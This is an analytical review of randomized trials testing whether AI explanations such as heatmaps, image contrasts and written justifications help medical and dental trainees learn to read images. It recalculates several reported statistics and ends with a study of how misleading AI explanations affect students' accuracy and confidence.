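One number in the paper cannot be right. Cheng and colleagues print a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, of 14.53 for the final accuracy of the HipGuide group. They also give the spread for the two parts of that score: 6.42 for sensitivity (the share of fractures that a student catches) and 14.03 for specificity (the share of normal films that a student correctly passes). Average accuracy in each group is midway between the two, as it should be when half the films show fractures. The spread of an average of two scores can never exceed the average of their spreads:

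$$\text{SD of accuracy}\le\frac{6.42+14.03}{2}\approx 10.2$$

The other results make it possible to work out the true value. A final score is the first score plus the gain, and the paper gives the spread of each (10.58 and 6.9) and the correlation between them (−0.83):

$$\text{SD}_{\text{final}}=\sqrt{10.58^2+6.9^2-2(0.83)(10.58)(6.9)}\approx 6.2$$

The same calculation for the control group gives 14.5, which matches its printed value of 14.53. Someone probably copied the control group's figure into the wrong column. The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the analysis, because a spread of about 6 reproduces the published p-value of 0.141, whereas 14.53 would have given about 0.25.

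The trial was also too small for the effect it found. A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed per group depends on the standardised effect $d$, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within them. Here that is 6.4 points divided by 8.2, or 0.78:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.7}{0.78^2}\approx 26$$

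The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 15 students per group instead of 26, the power falls to about 54%, which is the chance that the trial would detect a 6.4-point gain from heatmaps if the gain were real.

Low power also makes a positive result less trustworthy. In a trial this size, the gap had to exceed about 6.1 points to reach significance, and the observed gap barely did. If the true benefit were 3 points, most trials this size would show no significant difference, and any significant benefit they measured would be at least twice the true one.

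### Why the weaker students gained more

In the HipGuide group, the students who started lowest improved most. The correlation between first score and gain was −0.83, and a student who started 10 points below another typically gained about 5 points more. The control group showed almost no correlation (−0.02). Cheng and colleagues conclude that HipGuide particularly helps novices.

A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain why weaker students gained more. The group finished at 85 on average, with a spread of about 6, so few students can have been near 100. Luck explains part of the pattern, because someone who guesses badly on the first test will tend to do better on the next one and look like a weak student who improved. On a test of 100 films, however, this kind of luck would produce a correlation of only about −0.3.

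The weaker students' larger gains are probably real, since the spread of scores among students who used HipGuide fell from 10.6 to about 6, while the control group's rose from 11.4 to 14.5. But these students may have gained more because they had more room to improve, which is more plausible than heatmaps being especially suited to beginners. HipGuide's own accuracy is 91%, so a student who already scores 90% has little to learn from it, while one who scores 60% has a lot. The extra hundred films could also have helped the weaker students.

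### Lung nodules

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Tool and Trainer?*) reports two much larger experiments in which every group received the same number of cases. The participants were 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China, with an average age of about 23, and all were novices at reading scans. They had to decide whether a nodule on a chest CT scan was malignant.

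Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. In the AI version of the workshop, each scan had a green outline around the nodule, an estimated probability of cancer and seven measurements or descriptions, such as the nodule's volume and density. The trainees then classified 30 new scans and rated their confidence, and the top 3% of performers won 200 yuan (about 29 US dollars). Surgery and laboratory examination had confirmed the 15 cancers, and the 15 benign nodules had not changed significantly in three years. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and He and colleagues warned the trainees who used it that it could be wrong. The paper describes no feedback on these scans, so trainees who had the AI saw its predictions but not the true diagnoses.

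The first experiment divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Only the top two rows give unaided accuracy. They differ by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3, p = 0.034), or about one extra correct diagnosis per 30 scans. This comparison avoids the main fault of the hip-fracture trial because both groups watched the same instructor discuss the same ten cases. But the benefit is small, and it came partly from greater reluctance to diagnose cancer. When trainees from the AI workshop called a nodule malignant, they were right 70% of the time, up from 65%, but they caught 75% of the cancers, down from 79%. That drop is a concern because it means more missed cancers, although chance could explain it.

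The second experiment tested whether trainees also learn from an AI they use while working. It had three groups of 80 new participants. The results come from the last 15 scans, which everyone read unaided.

| Workshop | Scans 1–15 | Accuracy on scans 16–30, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 77.8% |
| Outline and cancer probability | No AI | 82.4% |
| No AI | Outline, probability and seven features | 87.7% |

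Trainees who had used the full AI on the first 15 scans beat the group without AI by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 13.8), or about one and a half scans out of 15. They had accepted 86% of the AI's correct classifications and rejected 76% of its wrong ones, so they hadn't simply copied it. This also means they got at most 86% of the first 15 scans right, slightly less than they later managed alone. The later scans may have been easier, but this would have helped every group.

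The outline and probability alone, shown only in the workshop, raised later accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.6, p = 0.015). The group with the full AI gained about 5 points more, but this can't be attributed to the richer explanation because the groups also differed in other ways, any of which could have produced the gap. The workshop group watched an instructor go through ten annotated cases, while the full-AI group worked through 15 and had to decide on each. The full-AI group also went straight from the last annotated scan to the unaided ones, whereas the workshop group had 15 unaided scans in between.

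Comparing the workshops in the two experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of the seven features. The full version raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the first experiment, and the reduced version raised it by 4.7 in the second. He and colleagues write that the reduced version had the smaller effect, but it had the larger effect on both accuracy and their confidence-weighted score, which rose by 0.68 points per scan with the full version and 0.86 with the reduced one. The participants and the scored scans differed between the experiments, so these results don't show that less explanation is better. But the experiments also provide no evidence that the seven features helped.

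The second experiment shows that novices can learn from an outline and a probability, without any stated reasons. It doesn't show that they needed the outline, since no group had the probability alone. Experiments that vary only the format are better evidence on that question. Practising with the outline may also have taught trainees less than practising with the full AI. Trainees who had used the full AI were better calibrated afterwards, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.6 points, against 9.3 for those who had practised without AI. The gap was 9.6 in the outline group, so those trainees had become more accurate but not better calibrated.

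He and colleagues also looked at whether trainees make the same mistakes as each other, which matters when one doctor checks another's reading. They grouped trainees into hypothetical committees of three and took the majority vote. In the first experiment, a committee would have been right 70.5% of the time without any AI and 73.3% after the AI workshop. If the members' errors had been unrelated, the figure after the workshop would have been 79.7%. This shortfall of 6.4 points was slightly larger than the 5.1 points without AI. In the second experiment, the shortfall was only 2.6 points for trainees who had practised with the AI. Learning from the same ten annotated cases may lead trainees to make the same mistakes, while working with the AI on cases of their own seems to do so less.

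### Chest X-rays with an answer key

Dao and colleagues found no benefit. They tested Chester, a free web tool that rates a chest X-ray for 14 findings and displays a saliency map when the user clicks "explain". The participants were 32 third-year medical students at the University of Montreal. The researchers balanced the groups for age, gender, earlier teaching and confidence before assigning students at random.

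All the students took a practice test at home on 15 X-rays, each with a short case note. They could search the web or use any other material, and one group could also use Chester. Everyone received the correct answers with explanations as soon as they submitted their own. They then took a second test of 15 X-rays with no help allowed.

| | With Chester in practice | Without Chester |
|---|---|---|
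| Practice test | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| Second test, unaided | 76.7% | 78.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The control group improved by 4.6 points more than the Chester group, which is less than the 6.7 points a single question is worth on this short test. The direct comparison of the two groups' improvements gives p = 0.36. Dao and colleagues note that the control group's improvement was significant and the Chester group's was not, and they ask whether a weak AI might hold learning back, which reads too much into the result.

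The Chester trial doesn't refute the hip-fracture result either. Judging from the published margins of error, Chester's effect on the second test could range from about 11 points worse to 7 or 8 points better, which includes the 6.4-point gain in the HipGuide trial. Dao and colleagues also overstate the contrast by quoting 88.87% as the later score of Cheng and colleagues' students, who had the heatmaps on screen when they achieved it.

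Chester's low accuracy is the most convincing reason for the lack of benefit, because students can't learn much about a sign from a tool that often misses it or points to the wrong place. Chester identified only 60% of the findings in the practice test correctly, so a student who copied it would have scored 9 out of 15, while the control group got about 10 right without it. HipGuide was much more accurate than the students who used it. Chester's task was also harder, with 14 possible findings instead of a single yes-or-no question, and Dao and colleagues warn that its map for consolidation might highlight the spine.

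Shaw and colleagues also mention the amount of training, since the hip students practised on 100 films with the AI and the chest students on 15. The amount probably matters when 15 films have to cover a dozen possible answers, with about one example of each. But 15 cases aren't always too few, because 15 annotated scans were enough for a clear gain in the lung-nodule experiment.

The answer key may matter even more. In Montreal, both groups were given the correct diagnosis and an explanation for every practice film, so they could then learn anything Chester's map might have taught them from a more reliable source. Most of the Chester users also said that they formed their own answer first and used the tool to check it, which would have limited its influence. They still rated its ease of use at 4.25 out of 5 and their likelihood of using it again at 4.13, which suggests that students' enthusiasm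 for a tool is a poor guide to whether it teaches them anything.

### Two trials from 2026

One dental trial was better controlled than most of the medical trials. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) taught students to judge how deep decay between neighbouring teeth had spread. All the students had a one-hour lesson from the same teacher on the same 20 X-rays, but one group saw each X-ray twice, once plain and once with coloured AI markings. The next day, 79 students graded 60 tooth surfaces on new X-rays without the AI.

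The AI group got 27.7 surfaces right on average and the control group 27.4, both slightly below their scores before the lesson (30.0 and 28.8). Neither group measurably improved, which limits what the trial can show about whether AI markings make a lesson more effective. The size of the students' errors rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.12 on a five-point scale in the control group and 0.09 in the AI group, though Alkattan and colleagues point out that only the control group's rise was significant. The AI group finished the final test faster, in 12.8 minutes against 15.8, but it had also been faster before the lesson.

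Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, studied cleft lip and palate, which affect about 1 in 700 births. A trainee may see few cases on prenatal ultrasound, and extra teaching would be most useful for rare conditions like this. The participants were 12 trainees with up to a year of experience and 12 junior radiologists with one to three years. In each of four weekly rounds, they studied 20 cases, with or without the AI's boxes and suggested diagnoses, and then took a 300-case exam. The same 200 cases appeared in every exam, and the other 100 were new each week.

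On the new cases, which are the better measure of learning, trainees who had studied with the AI averaged 90.9% and those who had studied without it averaged 89.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Junior radiologists scored 97.1% with AI training and 95.8% without it (p = 0.01). The gap was wider on the repeated cases, where the trainees' sensitivity ranged from 68% to 72% with AI training and from 55% to 63% without it. But each group had only six people, and the first exam came after the first training session, so the AI groups may have been ahead from the start because they happened to include slightly better readers.

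### What the AI competed against

The results depend heavily on what the comparison group received. The two largest gains came from trials in which that group had no guidance on the practice cases. The comparison students in the hip trial had no middle session, and the comparison trainees in the lung-nodule trial read their first 15 scans alone. The gain was smaller, between 3 and 5 points, when an instructor taught both groups in the lung-nodule workshops. There was no gain in Montreal, where everyone had the answers, or in the dental course, where everyone had the same teacher.

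One explanation is that the AI helps mainly by supplying an answer when nobody else does. He et al. compare their novices to a learning algorithm, which improves by seeing many labeled examples. If they are right, the labels need not come from an AI. They could come from biopsy results for scans in a hospital archive, which are more reliable than a model that is right on 25 scans out of 30. The trials differ in too many other ways to settle this, and none compared an AI's annotations with an expert's on the same practice cases. An AI would still have an advantage on films that no expert has time to annotate.

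All the trials below assigned participants at random. Unaided accuracy is for the AI-trained group first and the comparison group second.

| Trial and participants | Training with AI | Comparison group | Delay before test | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 30 medical students | 100 extra hip films with heatmaps | No extra films | 1 week | 84.9% vs 78.7% |
| He and colleagues, first experiment, 168 novice trainees | Workshop with full AI | Same workshop, no AI | None | 71.0% vs 67.8% |
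| He and colleagues, second experiment, 160 novice trainees | Workshop with outline and probability | Same workshop, no AI | After 15 unaided scans | 82.4% vs 77.8% |
| He and colleagues, second experiment, 160 novice trainees | 15 practice scans with full AI | Same scans, no AI | None | 87.7% vs 77.8% |
| Dao and colleagues, 32 medical students | 15 chest films with Chester and answer key | Same films and answer key | Not stated | 76.7% vs 78.3% |
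| Alkattan and colleagues, 79 dental students | Lesson with AI markings | Same lesson, no markings | 1 day | 46.2% vs 45.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 12 trainees | 20 ultrasound cases a week with AI | Same cases, no AI | Within the weekly round | 90.9% vs 89.5% |

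## Which kinds of explanation teach best?

Most of the trials with trainees compared AI with no AI, which doesn't isolate the explanation. That takes a stricter comparison, in which two groups study the same cases with the same correct answers and only one group sees explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines a similar comparison formally. After studying, everyone works through new cases without help, and the effect of the explanations is the difference between two averages:

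$$E_{\text{ex}}=\text{mean score after explanations}-\text{mean score after examples alone}$$

Few experiments with medical images come close to this standard, and the best of them taught crowd workers instead of medical trainees.

### Heatmaps added to correct answers

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person learned to recognise five species of butterfly, three handwritten Chinese characters or three kinds of retinal scan (normal, with swelling at the centre of the retina, known as macular oedema, or with fluid beneath the retina). Learners saw 20 images one at a time, chose a category for each and then received the correct label. Some also saw a heatmap, which flashed on and off over the image every half second. Immediately afterwards,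 learners took a test of 20 other images, without labels or heatmaps.

The heatmaps came from Class Activation Mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The software computed each map for the correct category, whatever the network would have predicted, so nobody studied a heatmap for a wrong diagnosis. The maps were finer than usual, with a grid of 16 by 16 cells.

Some groups learned from 20 randomly chosen images, and others from 20 that an algorithm picked. About 40 people took part in each combination of subject and teaching method.

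| Subject | Random images, label only | Random images, label and heatmap | Picked images, label only | Picked images, label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison. Heatmaps on random images added 11.5 points for retinal scans, 11.9 for Chinese characters and 2.1 for butterflies. The paper gives no margins of error, but a lower limit is easy to work out. Even if all learners were equally skilled, with 40 people per group and 20 questions each, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about

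$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.66\times 0.34}{40\times 20}}\approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. The butterfly result is therefore no bigger than chance would produce. The retinal result is too big to dismiss that way, even if real differences in skill doubled the standard error.

This experiment is better evidence for heatmaps themselves than the hip-fracture trial, because everyone was given the right answer and the heatmap still helped. Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that it worked so well on the retina because the scans all show the eye in the same position against a plain background, and because the network could locate the signs of disease precisely. Chest films seldom meet these conditions. The learners were also complete beginners and were tested minutes after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a week later.

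The choice of images mattered about as much as the heatmaps. Learners who saw retinal scans picked by an algorithm, with labels alone, scored 64.6%, slightly more than those who saw random scans with heatmaps. The algorithm assumes that a learner sorts images by a rule, keeps the rule after a correct answer and switches to another after a mistake. It works with 100 such rules and repeatedly adds the image that should do most to steer the learner away from bad rules.

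For the groups with heatmaps, Mac Aodha and colleagues changed the algorithm to favour typical images and clear maps. They scored how hard a map is to read by its entropy, where $e_j$ is the heat at pixel $j$, from 0 to 1, and $J$ is the number of pixels:

$$\text{difficulty}=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}e_j\log e_j$$

A fully hot or fully cold pixel adds nothing to the difficulty score, while a pixel at 0.4 adds about 0.37, so the easiest maps have sharp edges. The difficulty score measures only how the map looks, not whether the highlighted area contains a sign worth learning, so a sharp map that highlights a chest drain would count as easy.

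The new algorithm failed on the Chinese characters. Its fourth image showed the same character as the third in very different handwriting, and most learners got it wrong and went on to do poorly on that character in the test. The software had measured the similarity of images from the network's features. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, used those judgements instead, rated the clarity of the maps by hand and reached 65.4%. A teacher who uses a model to choose practice cases has to expect the same problem, because two films with similar features in the model may look unrelated to a beginner.

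### Contrasts between two diagnoses

A heatmap for pneumonia highlights the parts of an image that count towards that diagnosis, but some of them may be just as typical of other diseases. A student deciding between two diagnoses needs to see where they differ. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two seabirds, the crested auklet and the red-faced cormorant. An ordinary heatmap might highlight the auklet's crown, neck and beak, though the cormorant shares many of these features, while the paper's method highlights only the beak, which helps tell the two birds apart.

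The method starts from a photograph of each bird, which the network divides into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The software takes one cell of bird A, replaces the network's description of it with that of one cell of bird B, and recalculates the probability that the picture shows species B. With 49 cells in each picture, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps, and the software looks for the best one:

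$$(i^*,j^*)=\arg\max_{i,j}\ \log P\big(\text{species B}\mid \text{A with cell } i \text{ replaced by cell } j \text{ of B}\big)$$

The learner then sees the two real photographs, each with a highlighted region, and is told that A would look more like B if A's highlighted region looked like B's. Goyal and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, although the lesson doesn't include an altered picture.

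The test involved 26 graduate students of machine learning. In a session of about four minutes, each student studied two species using nine training photographs and then identified five test photographs without help. After a mistake in training, one version of the lesson showed the contrast, another showed a Grad-CAM heatmap and a third only told the student that the answer was wrong. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with contrasts, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with no explanation.

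People scored highest with contrasts, but the evidence is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that contrasts beat no explanation at a confidence level of 87% and beat Grad-CAM heatmaps at 51%. These correspond to p-values of about 0.13 and 0.49, so neither difference is significant, and the advantage over heatmaps could easily be luck. A second group of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning also did better with contrasts, scoring 72.4% compared with 61.7% without explanations, but the group is too small to settle much.

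The students also saw few explanations, because they were shown one only after a mistake. A student who got three of the nine training photographs wrong saw three explanations. This may be a sensible way to teach, but it makes any difference between formats harder to detect.

The highlighted regions in these contrasts lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two regions showed the same body part in only 20% of cases. In one example, the software proposed replacing a bird's head with another bird's long legs. That swap changes the network's answer but teaches a person nothing about heads or legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) introduced a method that matches the same body parts more often, and people taught with it classified birds more accurately than people taught with earlier methods. The experiment used images on which the new method had a particular advantage in matching parts, so the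 measured gain is an overestimate. The result still supports the advice a teacher would give, which is to compare the same body part across birds.

Medical researchers have gone further and altered the images. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, used a model that infers the hidden characteristics of a real X-ray, such as the patient's anatomy, switches the diagnosis, and generates the X-ray that the same patient would have had with the new diagnosis. The team recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online and paid them £6 each for about an hour.

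Each of the 18 trials in the study's teaching phase began with a real chest X-ray that was healthy or showed pneumonia or fluid around the lung. Participants also saw two versions of that X-ray, altered to show the other two conditions, and had to say which was which. Accuracy was 6.8% higher in the second nine trials than in the first nine (p = 0.04).

That rise is weak support for the format. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so any learning came from looking alone. The study had no control group that practised on ordinary films and no later test on real ones. Participants may simply have got used to an unfamiliar task. In the first block, where they diagnosed single films, accuracy hardly changed between the two halves (1.1%, p = 0.45), but the second half included AI-generated films, which makes the halves hard to compare. When Mohr and colleagues broke the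 rise down by pair of conditions, none of the changes they report was significant.

Mohr and colleagues had participants answer with a slider from 0 to 100 and scored accuracy by how close they came to the correct end. Someone who chose the correct side every time but only moved the slider to 67 would score 67%. Part of the 6.8% could therefore come from participants moving the slider closer to the ends, although separate confidence ratings did not change. The researchers also write that repeated exposure better aligned confidence with accuracy. But the correlation between the two was 0.01 in the first half and 0.12 in the second, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

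Participants in the first block were also significantly more accurate on real X-rays than on generated ones, and Mohr and colleagues accept that the generated films may contain artefacts or lack subtle signs. A student who practised on them might learn an inaccurate picture of pneumonia. To supply the missing feedback, the researchers propose that after a wrong answer the program describe the signs of each condition, such as the blunted angle at the bottom of the lung that suggests fluid. This is a good remedy because students would see the difference in the altered pair and also read what it is.

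For microscope slides, contrasting images may work better than heatmaps, because pathologists often recognise a tumour by the texture of a whole area. *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education* (Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that generates matching pairs of artificial tissue images. The network receives a list of random numbers, which fixes the general layout, and a label for the tumour type. Keeping the numbers and changing the label produces two pictures of what looks like the same piece of tissue with two different tumours. A pair qualifies for teaching only if a separate diagnostic model assigns both images the intended labels with high confidence. For thyroid tumours, 41% of 1,000 candidates passed this test. The network can also blend the labels to turn one tumour gradually into the other.

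Dolezal and colleagues used the method with pathology trainees and report that it improved their classification of a rare tumour subtype. But even when a pair of images passes the model's test, a pathologist still has to check it before a class sees it, because a diagnostic model can agree with a pair for the wrong reason. Many of the lung pairs showed textbook differences, such as glands in one type of cancer and keratin in the other. Others contained no tumour and differed only in the amount of dead tissue, and some images of squamous cancer had an orange tint.

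### Prototypes, examples, heatmaps and text

The most direct comparison of formats comes from a thesis at the University of Queensland. Barigye (2025), in *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, had 219 people learn to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The thesis's abstract and poster describe them only as novices, so they can't stand in for medical students without some caution. An online program assigned each person at random to one of five conditions:

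- prototypes, mock-ups that Barigye made by hand in the style of an existing kind of explanation
- examples, the four lesions in the collection that looked most like the current one
- a saliency map with the areas of diagnostic interest highlighted
- a written justification from GPT-5, with its prediction and confidence level
- no explanation

Everyone classified 40 lesions in two rounds, each with 6 for training followed by 14 for testing. Neither accuracy nor response time differed significantly between the conditions. Average accuracy was 56.5%, so participants beat guessing by fewer than three correct answers in 40.

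With about 44 people in each condition, a format that raised accuracy by 10 points would probably have stood out. But the result doesn't show that the formats are equally good, because hardly anyone learned the task. Twelve training lesions are very few for such a difficult distinction. The conditions also overlapped, since the prototypes, examples and saliency maps all came with a short written justification.

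Barigye found that participants' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed low, even though they had seen their poor results. In the survey afterwards, they preferred text, or text with pictures, to saliency maps alone, but the people who received text did not measurably learn more. An instructor who chose a format by asking students which one helped them would be relying on the same impression that misled these participants.

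There is one clear result on showing users similar cases, and it concerns how well they diagnose with that support more than what they learn from it. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, to diagnose skin lesions first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. Seeing the AI's probability for each of seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar cases did not improve it. Users were shown the four closest images for each diagnosis, 28 in all, and had to judge for themselves which set matched best.

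Using the images took an average of 16.5 seconds, against 4.6 seconds for the probabilities, and users opened fewer images as they went on. The study measured assisted accuracy rather than learning. Comparing cases could in principle teach more than reading a number, because it takes more thought, but only if students keep opening the images. Tschandl and colleagues note that their layout was one of many possible. A teacher could show a student two well-chosen cases instead of 28.

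The evidence on written explanations is also thin. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* concludes that explanations from language models did not yet suffice to teach people an active-learning strategy, a method of choosing the most informative cases to ask about next. That task is very different from diagnosis, and the models of 2025 are out of date. The paper also cites earlier studies in which machine-made explanations did help people learn, in the form of logic programs, texts and images. It remains unknown whether a current language model's written explanations teach diagnosis better than a plain correct answer does.

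None of these experiments shows that more information makes a better lesson. In the lung-nodule experiments of *Tool and Trainer?*, trainees also improved after a workshop that showed only an outline and a probability. The formats differ more clearly in what they leave the learner to do. A heatmap marks a location, and the learner has to find the sign there. A contrast narrows the search to the difference between its two halves, provided they otherwise match. Text can name the sign, but a beginner may still be unable to find it on the film, so there is good reason to pair text with a picture.

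### Turning a heatmap into a rule

An expert can do that work once for all the trainees before class. Tschandl and colleagues tried this with actinic keratoses, scaly patches that develop in sun-damaged skin and may progress to cancer. Some contain pigment and look like other dark spots. The team knew from an earlier study that AI recognised the pigmented ones much better than human experts did, and wanted to find out why.

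They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for their whole collection of training images. For each one, they compared the average heat in the surrounding skin with the average heat in the lesion:

$$\text{background ratio}=\frac{\text{mean heat per pixel outside the lesion}}{\text{mean heat per pixel inside the lesion}}$$

The ratio averaged 0.48 when the model predicted this diagnosis and 0.32 when it predicted anything else. For this diagnosis, the model gave unusual weight to the background, though it still used the lesion, which was about twice as hot as its surroundings.

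A number like this doesn't show whether the model was responding to hair, a surgeon's pen mark, the colour of the skin or something else. The researchers concluded that it was responding to sun damage, because ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses and also damages the skin around them. In a blog post, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that people tend to focus on the spot itself and ignore what seems irrelevant. They got the idea of looking at the background from an article that a reviewer had recommended.

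*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, which Tschandl and Kittler published with a colleague in 2018, already describes severe sun damage as typical of the skin around these lesions. The heatmaps added a hint that this known fact deserved more attention in diagnosis than people gave it.

The university then invited 650 fourth-year medical students with no previous knowledge of skin cancer detection, and the analysis covers 189 of them. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument), they diagnosed 25 images without AI, choosing among seven diagnoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they diagnosed the same images again, still without AI.

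| | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratoses and related lesions (6 images) | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| All 25 images | 55.2% | 59.1% |
| The other 19 images (calculated) | about 62% | about 63% |

The last row is calculated from the other two and is approximate because some students skipped questions, but it shows that nearly all of the overall gain came from actinic keratoses. The blog post makes the result sound better by saying that the lesson improved accuracy for pigmented lesions overall and not only for actinic keratoses.

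Tschandl and colleagues had no untaught group to show how much students improve just by seeing the images a second time. But a second look should have helped with all the diagnoses, and accuracy on the other 19 images, in the last row, barely changed, so the clue probably caused most of the rise. The students may have learned to recognise sun damage, or they may have become readier to answer "actinic keratosis" because the lecturer had just mentioned it. If they had given that answer indiscriminately, their accuracy on the other images would have fallen, and it didn't. Some of the 14.8 points could still come from guessing the new answer, though, and because the test repeated the same images, it doesn't show whether the students could use the clue on new patients.

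The test also flattered the rule by including so many of these lesions. They made up 6 of the 25 images (24%), compared with 43 of the 1,412 images (3%) in the main part of the study. Suppose, with invented figures, that sun damage surrounds 90% of actinic keratoses and 30% of all other lesions. The chance that a lesion in sun-damaged skin is an actinic keratosis is then

$$\frac{0.24\times0.9}{0.24\times0.9+0.76\times0.3}\approx 49\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.03\times0.9}{0.03\times0.9+0.97\times0.3}\approx 8\%$$

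The first figure applies to the students' test and the second to the larger collection. The same sign means about even odds of disease in the test but only weakly suggests it in the collection, so a teacher has to say how common the disease is when teaching the rule.

Weber, Sinz and colleagues (2021) followed up on the sign in *Perilesional Sun Damage Is a Diagnostic Clue for Pigmented Actinic Keratosis* and extended it to Bowen's disease, a very early form of skin cancer. Three of the five authors had worked on the 2020 study, so the group was building on its own idea. The sign has a known exception. The HAM10000 paper notes that some cases of Bowen's disease are caused by a papillomavirus instead of the sun, and the skin around those need not be damaged.

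The Vienna work suggests an order of steps for other diagnoses. The team completed the first three, and a new project could improve on the fourth and the last.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Choose a diagnosis that the model recognises better than people do | Spending class time on a sign that students already use |
| Measure the heatmaps across the whole collection | Building a rule on one striking picture |
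| Have an expert name the feature and explain why the disease would produce it | Shortcuts, such as chest drains or side markers |
| Count how often the sign appears with the disease and without it | A plausible sign that is just as common in other diagnoses |
| Put the rule into words, with its exceptions and how common the disease is | Students applying it everywhere |
| Test new images against an untaught group, and include healthy or harmless look-alikes that show the sign | Memory, practice and a readiness to give the newly taught answer |

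For actinic keratoses, the look-alikes in the last step would be harmless spots on sun-damaged skin. A student who has only learned to say "actinic keratosis" more often will get these wrong, while one who considers the surrounding skin as well as the lesion may get them right.

With this route, students never see the model's answer to an individual case, so they can't copy its mistakes, as they could with any on-screen explanation. Those mistakes include faulty advice of the kind that Tschandl and colleagues planted in another of their experiments. The quality of any single heatmap also matters less, because the expert looks for a pattern across thousands.

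Turning a model's explanations into rules takes expert time and limits what can be taught. Sun damage was easy to turn into a rule because it has a name, a known cause and a visible location. But a model may also rely on a faint combination of textures that dermatologists have no word for, which a lecturer cannot state as a rule. Matched pairs of images are more promising in such cases, because a student can see a difference that nobody has named.

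## When the model is wrong, do explanations help or mislead?

Most teaching tools show students the model's answer to each case along with an explanation, and some of those answers will be wrong. The explanation might help students catch the mistake, because they can check it. For example, if the model diagnoses a collapsed lung and the explanation highlights a chest drain, a student can notice the drain and reject the diagnosis. The explanation might instead make the mistake more convincing by attaching a sensible reason to it.

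A fair test shows two groups the same wrong answers from the model and gives explanations to only one group. Higher accuracy in the group with explanations would suggest that they help, and lower accuracy would suggest that they mislead. The group that sees only the answers is essential because people also accept wrong answers that come without reasons, as Hedman and colleagues found with made-up eardrum scores. The experiments so far have measured what people decide while the AI's output is on screen, so they provide evidence about over-reliance but little evidence about learning.

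### Novices with misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had finished their foundation courses but not begun their main hospital rotations. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups, which saw no explanation, correct AI-written explanations or misleading ones. The misleading explanations matched the correct ones in length and format, and many supported a particular wrong answer with accurate facts.

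The scores below come from Solan's news report on the trial, *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the others.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Mean confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
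| Share of wrong answers that fell on the targeted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Share of all answers that fell on the targeted option | 20% | 23% | 64% |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third, while the two-point gain from correct explanations was not significant. Both kinds raised students' confidence by the same amount, including on questions they got wrong. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

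How often students followed the misleading argument depended on the question. Where the argument was most persuasive, 82% chose the targeted option, compared with 18% of the control group. Where it was least persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The control group seems to have been guessing. With five options per question, a guesser would get 20% right and put a quarter of the wrong answers on any given wrong option, and these students' results were almost exactly that. They did not know enough to check an explanation, so the trial shows what happens when the material is too hard for the reader. This does happen in medical school, but it makes the trial a harsh test of the idea that readers catch mistakes by checking.

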